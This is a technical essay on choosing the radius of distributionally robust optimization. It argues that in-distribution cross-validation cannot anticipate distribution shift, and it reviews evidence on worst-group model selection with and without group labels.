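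If only the average cost under the distribution that produced the data matters, the best radius is 0.087, and cross-validation is a sound way to look for it. The average cost of a decision on held-out samples is an unbiased estimate of its expected cost on new data from the same source, so the validation scores estimate the excess-cost column up to a constant. The estimates do not have to be precise, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. A radius that is off by 0.05 adds only about 0.001 to the average cost, which is why five-fold cross-validation comes so close to the minimum.

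By the same measure, radii of 0.25 and 0.43 give costs about 0.013 and 0.059 higher than necessary. A user who accepts this extra cost needs a reason that the average cost does not capture, such as needing a certificate to hold, disliking variable costs, or expecting the distribution to change.

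## Why in-distribution validation cannot see a shift

Cross-validation can measure how much a larger radius hurts performance while the distribution stays the same, but it cannot measure how much that radius would help if the distribution changed, however much in-distribution data the user has.

### The argument

In-distribution validation uses only samples from the training distribution P. Under both holdout and the bootstrap, P and the sample size N determine the probability of every possible data set, and therefore of every split, score and selected radius. The distribution P′ under which the decision will be used has no effect on these probabilities.

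Two worlds can have the same P but different P′. For example, the mean of the ten bets could stay at μ in one world and drop to μ/2 in the other just after the last sample arrives. The 100 samples have the same distribution in both worlds, so nobody can use them to tell the worlds apart.

The best radius differs between the two worlds. It is 0.087 if the mean stays and about 0.57 if it halves, as calculated below.

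A rule based only on such scores therefore selects each radius with the same probability in both worlds, so it cannot be right in both. In the ten-bet example, the points μ and μ/2 lie 0.5 apart, so for any decision x the two excess costs add up to at least 0.0625. This means every such rule has an average excess cost of at least 0.031 in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited data from P. For comparison, SAA's excess cost without a shift is 0.0005 at N = 10,000.

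Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work by Sutter and colleagues, state in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible from the training sample alone. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly argues that ordinary training leaves a classifier's performance on a different distribution underspecified by definition, because it estimates risk on data from the original one.

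*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in practice, one training procedure can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. The same thing happens on a small scale with the ten bets. SAA and a radius of 0.174 do equally well when nothing changes, but after the mean halves, their average excess costs are 0.175 and 0.092.

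### The ten bets after a shift

Suppose that the mean moves from μ to cμ, where c is a positive number. The expansion that gave the best radius without a shift now gives

average excess cost = ½ (d/N + (1 − c)² + ε² − 2εb), with b ≈ 1.044 − 0.957c.

Here 1.044 is the average length of the sample mean, and 0.957 is the average true profit per unit staked before the shift. The best radius is b, or zero if b is negative. The best radius grows by about 0.1 for each tenth that the mean loses.

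The table gives the average excess cost at N = 100, measured against the best decision after the shift.

| Radius | No shift | Mean halves | Mean grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.304 |
| 0.43 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.436 |
| No bets | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

After the mean halves, SAA loses 0.05 on average, which is worse than placing no bets, while a radius of 0.43 still earns 0.10. If the mean grows instead, each increase in the radius lowers earnings, so SAA is the best of the five. A radius of 0.43 then earns 0.69, up from 0.40 before the shift, but SAA earns 0.95.

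The certificates also fail under a shift. At a radius of 0.43, the certificate bounds the true cost of the robust decision in almost all samples when there is no shift, but in only about 8 percent of samples after the mean halves.

The tuned radius becomes less useful against a shift as the sample grows. The best radius without a shift falls like 1/N, to 0.0009 at N = 10,000, whereas the best radius after a halving falls only from 0.57 to 0.50. At N = 100, the tuned radius of 0.087 happens to remove about a quarter of SAA's excess cost after the halving, but at N = 10,000 the tuned radius removes less than half a percent. The tuned radius is correct for the noise that remains in the sample, which is what the validation data can measure.

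### Choosing a classifier without group labels

A known result on classifiers has the same structure. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) study subpopulation shift, where a classifier learns from a mixed population and is judged by its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. They state that without group labels in the training or validation data, no selection rule can be provably better than choosing the model with the highest average validation accuracy. For any other rule, there are groups for which the model it selects has no better worst-group accuracy than this one.

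This is a remark in their appendix that rests on a theorem of Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. The theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is one for a misclassified example and zero otherwise, and a φ-divergence ball of any positive radius. Write R(θ) for the error rate of classifier θ and R_adv(θ) for its worst-case error rate over the ball. If R_adv(θ₁) < 1, then

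R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).

If R_adv(θ₁) = 1, then every classifier with an error rate at least as high as R(θ₁) also has a worst-case error rate of 1. The same is true of the empirical versions of both quantities.

The proof uses the fact that the 0-1 loss takes only two values. Among the worst reweightings there is always one that gives a single weight to all misclassified examples and another to all correct ones, because averaging the weights within each set changes neither the average loss nor the total probability and, by convexity, cannot increase the divergence. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate p. Hu and colleagues then show that it increases with p until it reaches one. For a χ²-ball of radius ε, the formula is

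R_adv = p + √(ε p(1 − p)) for p up to 1/(1 + ε), and 1 above that.

With ε = 1, an ordinary error rate of 5 percent becomes a worst-case rate of 27 percent, and 10 percent becomes 40 percent. The ball raises the error rates but never changes their ranking. Hu and colleagues point out that selecting hyperparameters by the worst-case error rate therefore selects those with the lowest ordinary error rate.

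A direct argument gives the remark about groups. Let every group make up at least a share α of the population. Suppose that model A has the highest average accuracy, with an error rate of 5 percent, and that another rule selects model B, with an error rate of 6 percent. If α is 10 percent, A's errors can fill at most half of any group, so its worst-group accuracy is at least 50 percent. But one possible group of that size contains all of B's errors, and there B's accuracy is 40 percent. (This takes the validation accuracies as exact.)

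The remark does not recommend selecting by average accuracy. If A's errors all fall in one small group and B's are spread evenly, B has much better worst-group accuracy, but we cannot tell from the validation set whether this is the case. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a provably better rule needs prior knowledge or assumptions about the groups. In their test on face photographs, selecting by average accuracy led to worst-group accuracy 27 points lower than selecting with a validation set that had group labels.

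The theorem does not apply to the ten bets, whose cost takes many values. Scoring by worst-case cost does change the choice there, but only by an amount the user supplies. If the user scores each decision by its worst-case cost over a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the validation data, the score is the ordinary validation cost plus r‖x‖, and the selected radius is the holdout radius plus r (before any cut-off at zero).

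### Guarantees that assume unchanged data

Choosing the radius from a theorem does not solve the problem either. Guarantees like that of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cover only sampling error. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees also require the radius to vanish as N grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting rather than against shifts of any real size. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they explain that earlier work shrinks the radius in proportion to 1/N to handle finite-sample fluctuations, while they keep it fixed to handle an actual change between training and testing.

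The triangle inequality from the first section gives a radius large enough to cover a shift. Let ε_cov be a radius that covers P with 95 percent probability, and suppose that P′ lies within a Wasserstein distance Δ of P. Whenever the ball of radius ε_cov covers P, the distance from the data to P′ is at most ε_cov + Δ, so a ball of radius ε_cov + Δ covers P′ with at least 95 percent probability. As N grows, ε_cov goes to zero and this radius goes to Δ.

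The same addition works for loss-aware radii. In the ten-bet example, a radius of 0.43 bounds the cost of every set of stakes when the distribution doesn't change, so 0.93 is enough when the mean moves by at most 0.5. This is more than necessary, because sampling error and shift are rarely in the same direction. If the mean halves, a radius of 0.74 bounds the cost of every set of stakes with 95 percent probability. At 0.93 the robust decision is close to placing no bets, and its average excess cost after the halving is about 0.08, compared with 0.024 at 0.43.

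Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues, in *The Distributionally Robust Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, prove a bound of this form for linear regression. They compare two distributions only through the prediction errors of linear predictors, which makes the distance much smaller than the Wasserstein distance in high dimensions. For the square-root LASSO, their bound holds with high probability for all coefficients θ at once:

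error under P′ ≤ error on the data + (ε_cov + Δ)(1 + ‖θ‖₁),

where both errors are root-mean-square errors and ε_cov and Δ use their distance. Here ε_cov shrinks like N^(−1/4) when the data are bounded, whatever the dimension.

The radius that Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend is still large. In a simulation with ten predictors, only one of which matters, it is more than ten times the usual recommendation, and the fitted model uses none of the predictors until the sample size reaches about 2,200. With 2,500 observations, the model fitted with their radius predicted shifted test data better than the model fitted with the usual one. However, they drew that test data from the worst distribution in a ball of their radius. The simulation therefore confirms that the method protects against the shift it assumes, but gives no reason to expect a shift of that size.

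An oversized theoretical radius can protect against a shift by accident. With ten bets and 100 samples, covering P takes a radius of at least 2.3, and bounding the cost takes 0.43. The difference is a slack of about 1.9, and the cost bound would still hold if the mean moved by up to that distance. With one bet and the same 100 samples, the radii are about 0.37 and 0.20, which leaves a slack of only 0.17. The slack depends on the dimension, the sample size and the tightness of a proof, not on the expected shift, and it shrinks as data accumulate even if the shift does not. For the ten bets the slack is also useless, because at a radius of 2.3 the user places no bets.

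Li and colleagues bound the excess cost under P′ directly. Apart from a term that does not depend on ε, their bound is

L × (distance from the ball to P′) + a penalty that grows with ε,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss and the ball lies around P. A ball of radius ε reduces the distance to P′ from Δ to Δ − ε, or to zero once ε exceeds Δ. For SAA the first part is L × Δ, and they give an example in which this linear dependence on Δ cannot be improved. The radius that makes the bound smallest depends on Δ, which has to come from outside the sample.

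### If no shift comes

The tuned radius is the best choice for a user who is sure that the distribution will never change. For anyone else, the choice depends on how likely a shift is. Suppose that the mean halves with probability q and otherwise stays the same. The average over both outcomes is again a parabola in ε, with its minimum at about 0.087 + 0.48q. A radius of 0.25 is therefore best for a user who estimates q at about one third, and it beats 0.087 for any estimate above roughly 17 percent. A radius of 0.087 is optimal if q = 0, or if the mean is equally likely to halve or to grow by half. Cross-validation selects 0.087 whatever the value of q, because the validation scores contain no information about q.

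### If the ball does not resemble the shift

A more serious difficulty is that a larger radius may protect against the wrong change. Suppose the mean of the ten bets shifts by 0.5 at right angles to μ. This adds 0.125 to the average excess cost at every radius, so the best radius stays at 0.087. The same is true of a shift in a random direction. Robustness lowers the average excess cost only if the shift tends to reduce the profit of the bets the user has chosen.

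The ball's guarantee bounds the worst-case loss, and it still holds whichever direction the mean moves. A user who fears a large loss has reason to want that guarantee, but one who wants to stay close to the best decision wherever the mean goes does not.

The worst distribution in a ball can also look unlike any change that people expect. For the square-root LASSO, Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this distribution adds to the outcome an error proportional to the model's prediction error, and moves every predictor by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss most. Some measurement errors might resemble this, but a change in the customers or patients that a model serves usually would not.

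For classifiers, Hu and colleagues find φ-divergence balls too permissive. They prove that if the model is unrestricted and P is known exactly, robust training with standard losses leads to the classifier that is best under P, which is also the goal of ordinary training. They propose restricting the shifts that the ball allows.

Outliers are another problem. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst group. It became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 hardest-to-fit cases from the 5,049 in the training set. DRO gives more weight to high-loss examples, so it had been concentrating on cases that were probably noise.

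These findings weaken the case for large radii, but they do not strengthen the case for the tuned radius, because choosing the ball poorly does not make the validation scores any more informative about P′.

### If accuracy carries over

The strongest evidence for in-distribution validation is that models that do well on the original distribution often do well on others. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite, wildlife and pose-estimation data. The correlations held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations, but were weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a tissue classification data set. Later work on language models treats the pattern as routine. *Do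 Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) statistically removes the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results on different shifted test sets.

The model with the best validation score is not always the best choice after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data sets on which higher accuracy on the original distribution went with lower accuracy on the shifted one. On such data, selecting by in-distribution performance necessarily misses the models that do best after the shift. They add that studies which select this way cannot discover the inverse relationship.

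Two papers from 2025 question how common the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show this correlation because they leave out the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful. Spurious correlations are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere, such as a background that happens to go with a label.

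Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, find that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is often an artifact of averaging over unlike examples. They search the shifted data for coherent subsets on which the correlation breaks down. In chest X-ray diagnosis, for example, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was high (MIT LIDS, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*).

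Whether performance before a shift predicts performance after it also depends on what varies between the models. In the ten-bet example, SAA's excess cost with 50, 100 and 200 samples is 0.100, 0.050 and 0.025 without a shift, and 0.225, 0.175 and 0.150 after the mean halves. These points lie exactly on a line, and the models that do better before the shift also do better after it. If we instead fix N = 100 and raise the radius from 0.087 to 0.43, the excess cost rises from 0.046 to 0.105 without a shift but falls from 0.130 to 0.024 after the mean halves.

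The radius is meant to trade performance on the original distribution for protection elsewhere, so an inverse relationship between in-distribution and shifted performance is most likely when the radius varies. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on faces, training on the hardest share of the examples, a form of DRO, lowered average accuracy from 95 to 83 percent and raised worst-group accuracy from 54 to 66 percent. A correlation between in-distribution and shifted performance across models of very different quality is good evidence that a better architecture or more data will help after a shift, but much weaker evidence about the radius.

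### If the data contain earlier shifts

Validation data often do contain a shift. People collect data over months, from several hospitals or in several cities, and then call the pooled samples identically distributed. Such data may show how much the distribution tends to shift.

A random split hides this record because it puts samples from every period into both parts. Suppose the mean vector of the ten bets shrinks steadily from a length of 1.25 to 0.75 over the 100 samples, so that its length still averages 1. Five-fold cross-validation with random folds, averaging the costs, gives a radius of about 0.11, the same as without a decline. Holding out the last 20 samples instead gives about 0.35 on average. If the decline continues, the best radius for the next 20 draws is about 0.37. The chronological split works because its validation data differ from its training data in the same way that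 the future differs from the past. This is out-of-distribution validation, and it assumes that the next shift will resemble the last one.

Validation data may also contain too few examples of the shift to be useful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts. In all but one of its data sets, the minority groups that expose the shortcut had only two samples each, so a long search over hyperparameters can find a model that classifies both correctly by chance. Validation scores substantially overestimated test performance, and on the data sets with more complex shortcuts they sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters.

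## Experiments on what the validation data contain

An average validation score can be good even when the model does poorly on a small group, because the average gives that group little weight. If someone knows which examples belong to the group, they can score it separately. But if all the validation data come from before a change, or from a different place than where the model will be used, no way of scoring them can show how well the model will do under the new conditions.

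In the ten-bet example, suppose that one draw in ten comes from a subgroup with mean μ/2, while the mean over all draws is still μ. The average validation cost depends only on the overall mean, so the radius that minimizes it is still about 0.087. At that radius, the average excess cost within the subgroup is 0.13, the same as when the overall mean halved. If the user also has ten samples from the subgroup, they can instead pick the radius with the lowest average cost on those samples. With so few samples the chosen radius varies a lot, but it averages about 0.56, and the excess cost within the subgroup falls to about 0.05.

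### Average scores and worst-group scores

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, took movie reviews labeled positive or negative and added the meaningless opening "so ," to 95 percent of the negative reviews and 5 percent of the positive ones. The training and validation data both have this pattern. The groups are the four combinations of label and opening, with or without "so ,". A classifier that looked only for "so ," would have 95 percent average accuracy but zero accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training came close to this, with 95.1 percent average accuracy and 2.2 percent on the worst group.

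Their robust method trains the classifier alongside an adversary, a language model that learns to put more weight on reviews with a high loss. The classifier learns to do well under those weights. A Kullback-Leibler radius limits the adversary in principle, but Michel and colleagues fix a "temperature" instead. A lower temperature lets the adversary move further from the data.

They then compared four ways of selecting a model. The first uses the average error on the validation set. The second computes each classifier's validation loss under the weights of every adversary saved during training, and keeps the classifier whose largest loss is lowest. The third does the same after discarding any adversary whose estimated divergence from the data exceeds log 10. The fourth uses group labels in the validation set. The table gives worst-group validation accuracy in percent.

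| Selection score | Choosing when to stop training | Choosing hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Adversarial score | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial score with the log 10 limit | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Group labels | 51.0 | 38.3 |

The zero comes from choosing among 50 epochs of one training run, not from choosing a radius. The hyperparameter column is more relevant because one of the three settings that varied was the temperature (the others were the adversary's learning rate and an averaging window). Selecting by average error does about as well there as selecting by the adversarial scores, and all the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of 11 to 13 points. Michel and colleagues had probably already used their adversarial score to stop each of the seven runs at a sensible epoch, so there were no very bad models left to choose.

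The limit of log 10 acts as a radius for the validation score. A distribution that puts all its weight evenly on a tenth of the data has a divergence of log 10 from the data, so the limit rules out a complete shift to any smaller group. That includes each of the two rare groups, which hold about 2.5 percent of the data each if the classes are equally common. Michel and colleagues chose the limit from preliminary experiments. Despite the theorem about the 0-1 loss, the adversarial score can also rank classifiers differently from the average error, because a language model can express only some reweightings, and this restriction is an assumption about what vulnerable groups look like.

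Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, made a similar comparison on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training data appear against water. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that use no group labels in training:

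- CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the worst share α of the training examples. (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk.) Here α does the work of a radius, and a smaller α means a larger ambiguity set.
- Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that this network finds hard.
- Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first one misclassified.

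They tuned each method once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
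| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6 percent on Waterbirds and 47.2 percent on CelebA when tuned for worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Every robust method scored lower on both datasets when tuned for average accuracy.

Only part of this effect comes from a radius. For CVaR DRO, the tuned settings include α. For Just Train Twice, they are the training time of the first network, the extra weight, and general settings such as the learning rate and regularization strength. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, which can by themselves hurt a small group.

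Average accuracy is a poor guide because the vulnerable groups are small. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of the CelebA training images. Just Train Twice raised accuracy on them from 47 percent under ordinary training to 81 percent, which by itself would add only 0.3 points to average accuracy. Overall, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy by 7.6 points, so selecting on that measure would favor ordinary training.

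### How much of the gain depends on group labels

A comparison between a robust method and ordinary training is fair only if both have the same validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned both for worst-group accuracy, CVaR DRO beat ordinary training by 3.3 points on Waterbirds, 17.2 on CelebA, and 0.1 and 3.1 on two text data sets. So when both methods had the same group labels for validation, the ambiguity set made a large difference on only one of the four data sets.

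Zhai and colleagues got similar results when they gave every method a validation set with group labels. χ²- and CVaR-based DRO beat ordinary training by 12 to 14 points on CelebA but fell behind it on COMPAS. On CivilComments, where the classifier must sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic, one DRO method did slightly better than ordinary training and the other slightly worse.

They also ran experiments on CelebA without group labels. They fixed α at 0.2, saved the network after each of 30 epochs, and used various rules to choose one. The DORO variants set aside the 0.5 percent of examples with the highest loss as probable outliers, then find the highest-loss share of the rest. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

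| Training method | Epoch chosen by worst-group accuracy | Epoch chosen by average accuracy | Epoch chosen by loss on the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

When the validation data include group labels, the best robust method is 18 points ahead of ordinary training, but no robust method is ahead without them. Scoring by the loss on the worst fifth of the validation examples, which is the robust objective itself, does not help much. Compared with scoring by the average, it is better for the χ² methods, though by less than the uncertainty in the estimates, and worse for the others.

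The columns without group labels still slightly overstate CVaR-DORO's performance. Its settings, α = 0.2 and an outlier fraction of 0.5 percent, gave the best worst-group accuracy in the main experiment, so group labels had already influenced the method before the epoch was chosen. Zhai and colleagues call model selection without group labels a large open question and note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had pointed out the same difficulty.

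The pattern is less uniform in Michel and colleagues' experiments on toxic tweets. They defined groups by label and by the variety of English, which a classifier estimated. On the larger of two data sets, without group labels, a method using a Kullback-Leibler ball had a worst-group accuracy of 17.5 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for ordinary training. With group labels in the validation set, the method reached 43.1 percent and ordinary training 34.1 percent, so the method went from 2 points behind to 9 points ahead.

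Labels did not help on the smaller data set. Ordinary training stayed at 53 percent, the Kullback-Leibler ball fell from 54.1 to 49.4 percent, and the method with a trained adversary fell from 69.1 to 63.1 percent. A likely reason is that some groups are tiny, which makes the lowest group accuracy on the validation set very noisy.

The number of validation labels needed depends on how much the candidate models differ in accuracy. Liu and colleagues retuned Just Train Twice on smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.9 percent with a tenth of the validation set (about 120 images) and 76.0 percent with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was 82.2 percent even with a twentieth (993 images). If those images have the same group proportions as the training data, only eight or nine show blond men. A handful of examples is enough to distinguish a model with 40 percent accuracy on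 a group from one with 80 percent, but not 75 percent from 80.

### The radius that worst-group tuning selects

Tuning on the right group does not bring the radius up to the theoretical value. Zhai and colleagues prove that if α is the share of the smallest group, the average loss on the worst share α of the data bounds the loss on every group. A larger α means a smaller radius. The smallest group's share in CelebA is 0.0085, but the best values of α in their experiments were 0.1 for CVaR DRO and 0.25 for χ²-DRO.

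The gap is large when expressed as a radius. With φ(t) = (t − 1)², a χ²-ball contains a group with share α once its radius reaches 1/α − 1, which is about 116 for blond men. Zhai and colleagues' bound uses a larger radius, (1/α − 1)², or about 13,500. With the same formula, the tuned α = 0.25 gives a radius of 9. The smallest ball that contains the group therefore has about 13 times the tuned radius, and the ball in the bound about 1,500 times. Tuning gave the smaller radius even though the validation data contain the vulnerable group and the score measures performance on it directly.

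Outliers are one possible explanation. The theoretical radius protects every set of 0.85 percent of the images, including a set of mislabeled ones. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5 percent of CelebA is noise. If those images have the highest losses, they make up more than half of the worst 0.85 percent, and the network trains mostly on noise. A larger α reduces their share of the images that the network trains on.

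A tuned radius is hard to carry over from one training setup to another. Liu and colleagues also tuned CVaR DRO on CelebA with group labels, and their best α was 0.0085, exactly the share of blond men. Zhai and colleagues' best α was twelve times larger, yet the results were similar. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4 percent for Liu and colleagues and 66.4 percent for Zhai and colleagues, and average accuracy was 82.5 and 82.8 percent. The two teams defined the CelebA subgroups differently and used different training recipes, and regularization and training time can apparently make up for a large difference in α.

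### Worst-group tuning in 2026

Recent work has made worst-group selection explicit. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, study an ambiguity set in which a share ε of the probability may move anywhere within a region that holds most of the data. The worst-case cost is then

(1 − ε) × average cost + ε × highest cost in the region.

Here ε is a share of probability rather than a distance. For classification, this set is combined with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs group labels during training.

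They tested the methods on CivilComments with 16 groups, defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic. For each method, they tried 21 values of ε from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They chose the training epoch by the lowest average loss, so they used group labels to select the radius but not the epoch. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The scale of ε differs between methods.

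| Method | Chosen ε | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | no | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| Contamination set | 0.6 | no | 89.9 | 18.5 |
| CVaR DRO | 0.05 | no | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 0.5 | no | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| GroupDRO | none | yes | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Contamination set with GroupDRO | 0.45 | yes | 82.8 | 51.6 |

A user who saw only average accuracy would prefer ordinary training to all but one of the robust methods, even though it misclassifies almost every comment in one group. The exception is training with the plain contamination set, which has the highest average accuracy but misclassifies more than four in five comments in its worst group.

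Worst-group tuning can improve a method only as much as its ambiguity set allows. The three methods trained without group labels had the same validation labels as the best method, but none reached 25 percent. Their ambiguity sets shift weight towards hard comments in general, whereas GroupDRO shifts weight between the groups evaluated in the test.

The 2.2 percent also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed word features to compare objectives rather than maximize accuracy. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the same data, used group labels to choose the epoch, and got 64.6 percent worst-group accuracy from ordinary training. A stronger model and better model selection can matter more than a robust objective.

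Group labels are sometimes unavailable even for validation. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) estimate the groups instead in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They adapt large pretrained models for tabular data by updating only a small share of the parameters, 0.016 percent in the main case. Within each class, they cluster the training examples by the model's internal representation, treat each cluster as a group, and minimize the loss of the worst group. They then keep the version of the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy over the estimated groups. This variant of their method has no radius because it allows every mixture of the groups, and the number of clusters determines how finely the protected groups are divided.

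Average worst-group accuracy across five data sets, with tasks such as predicting income and loan default, rose from 47.9 percent for the pretrained model to 72.6 percent. Kim and colleagues used the true groups, which combine a binary attribute with the class label, only for testing.

This is the strongest evidence here that selection can work without group labels, but each group is defined by a class label and an attribute, and the class label is already known. Much of the gain may therefore come from balancing the classes, which doesn't require knowing the attribute. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches GroupDRO on CivilComments. Using the estimated groups also means assuming which groups matter, and Zhai and colleagues remark that a provably better rule needs such an assumption.

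Kim and colleagues also report that accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose from 73.8 to 79.3 percent. This average gives a rare group as much weight as a common one, so it does not measure how much accuracy the method loses on the original population.

### Validation data without the later conditions

Group labels cannot recover later conditions that are absent from the data. Chen and colleagues tuned methods on one part of California and tested them on another, which gives some idea of how much performance drops when this happens.

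The task is to predict house values from eight features. The model was trained on the eastern half of the data and tested on the western 20 percent, where the mix of coastal and inland homes is different. The 30 percent in between was left out. To choose the radius, the experiment used cross-validation over 34 geographic blocks in the eastern half, so the validation homes came from different places than the training homes. This is more demanding than a random split, but all the validation homes are still in the east.

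As a diagnostic comparison, each setting was also chosen directly on the western test data. The table shows the average absolute error in thousands of dollars.

| Method | Setting chosen in the east | Setting chosen on western data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (no setting) | 126.6 | 126.6 |
| Ridge regression | 132.0 | 99.9 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 126.6 | 111.1 |
| Wasserstein ball | 123.2 | 98.1 |
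| Contamination set | 106.9 | 93.1 |

The Wasserstein ball improves on ordinary training by $3,400 when its radius is chosen on eastern data and by $28,500 when it is chosen on western data, so about seven-eighths of the larger gain depends on western data. The contamination set keeps more of its gain without western data, $19,700 out of $33,500. Choosing the radius on western data helps CVaR DRO a little and does not help the χ²-ball.

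Ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, is the worst method in the table when its penalty is chosen on eastern data. With a penalty chosen on western data, it comes within $2,000 of the Wasserstein ball and beats every robust method tuned in the east. The choice of tuning data mattered more than the choice between a standard penalty and an ambiguity set.

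The comparison is imperfect. The western choice is optimistic because it uses the test data themselves, and it minimizes the average of the worst 2 percent of errors rather than the average error. Chen and colleagues also searched a wider range of values for it. But the Wasserstein radius (2) and the ridge penalty (5) chosen on the western data were both on the eastern list of candidates. Cross-validation did not pick them because they did not give the lowest error on eastern homes.

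Test data can also contain groups that are absent from the training data. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) predict star ratings from the text of Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews, treating each reviewer as a group. They compared accuracy on held-out reviews by reviewers in the training data with accuracy on reviews by new reviewers. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training in percent.

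| Data set | Average, known reviewers | Average, new reviewers | Worst known reviewer | Worst new reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.7 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 64.7 | 63.2 | 26.7 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 65.2 | 63.0 | 41.0 | 18.0 |

Average accuracy is 1.5 to 4 points lower on new reviewers than on known ones, and accuracy on the worst reviewer is about half as high. Part of this second drop occurs because the held-out data contain about twice as many new reviewers as known ones, and the minimum over a larger group tends to be lower. Still, accuracy on the worst known reviewer is a poor estimate of accuracy on the worst new one.

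Liu, Zhang and colleagues next asked which validation score best predicts worst-reviewer accuracy on the test data. They trained 16 models with Just Train Twice, varying the training time of the first network and the extra weight rather than a radius. They ranked the models by several scores on validation reviews from people outside the training set, and compared these rankings with the ranking by worst-reviewer accuracy on test reviews from a third group of people.

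Accuracy on the worst validation reviewer was not a reliable guide to the test ranking. The cosine similarity between its ranking and the test ranking was 0.72 on Amazon, 0.92 on Yelp and 0.93 on IMDB, compared with 0.74, 0.94 and 0.92 for average accuracy. A weighted sum of the losses of the worst-served tenth of reviewers, with the most weight on the very worst, did better, at 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95.

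One reason is that the worst reviewer in the validation data is a different person from the worst reviewer in the test data. Another is noise, since a model's accuracy on a reviewer with 75 reviews can change only in steps of 1.3 points, and 37.5 percent of the models tied on worst-reviewer accuracy. The rankings come from one set of 16 models and have no error bars, so their exact order is uncertain. But they suggest that worst-group selection works best when the validation data contain the same groups the model will be used on, as with Waterbirds and CelebA.

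Kim and colleagues also tested their method when the population changes. They trained income classifiers on census data from one US state and applied them to another. Averaged over three pairs of states, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2 percent for the pretrained model to 68.3 percent with estimated groups. A second version, whose ambiguity set mixes predictions based on different subsets of the training data, reached 71.9 percent.

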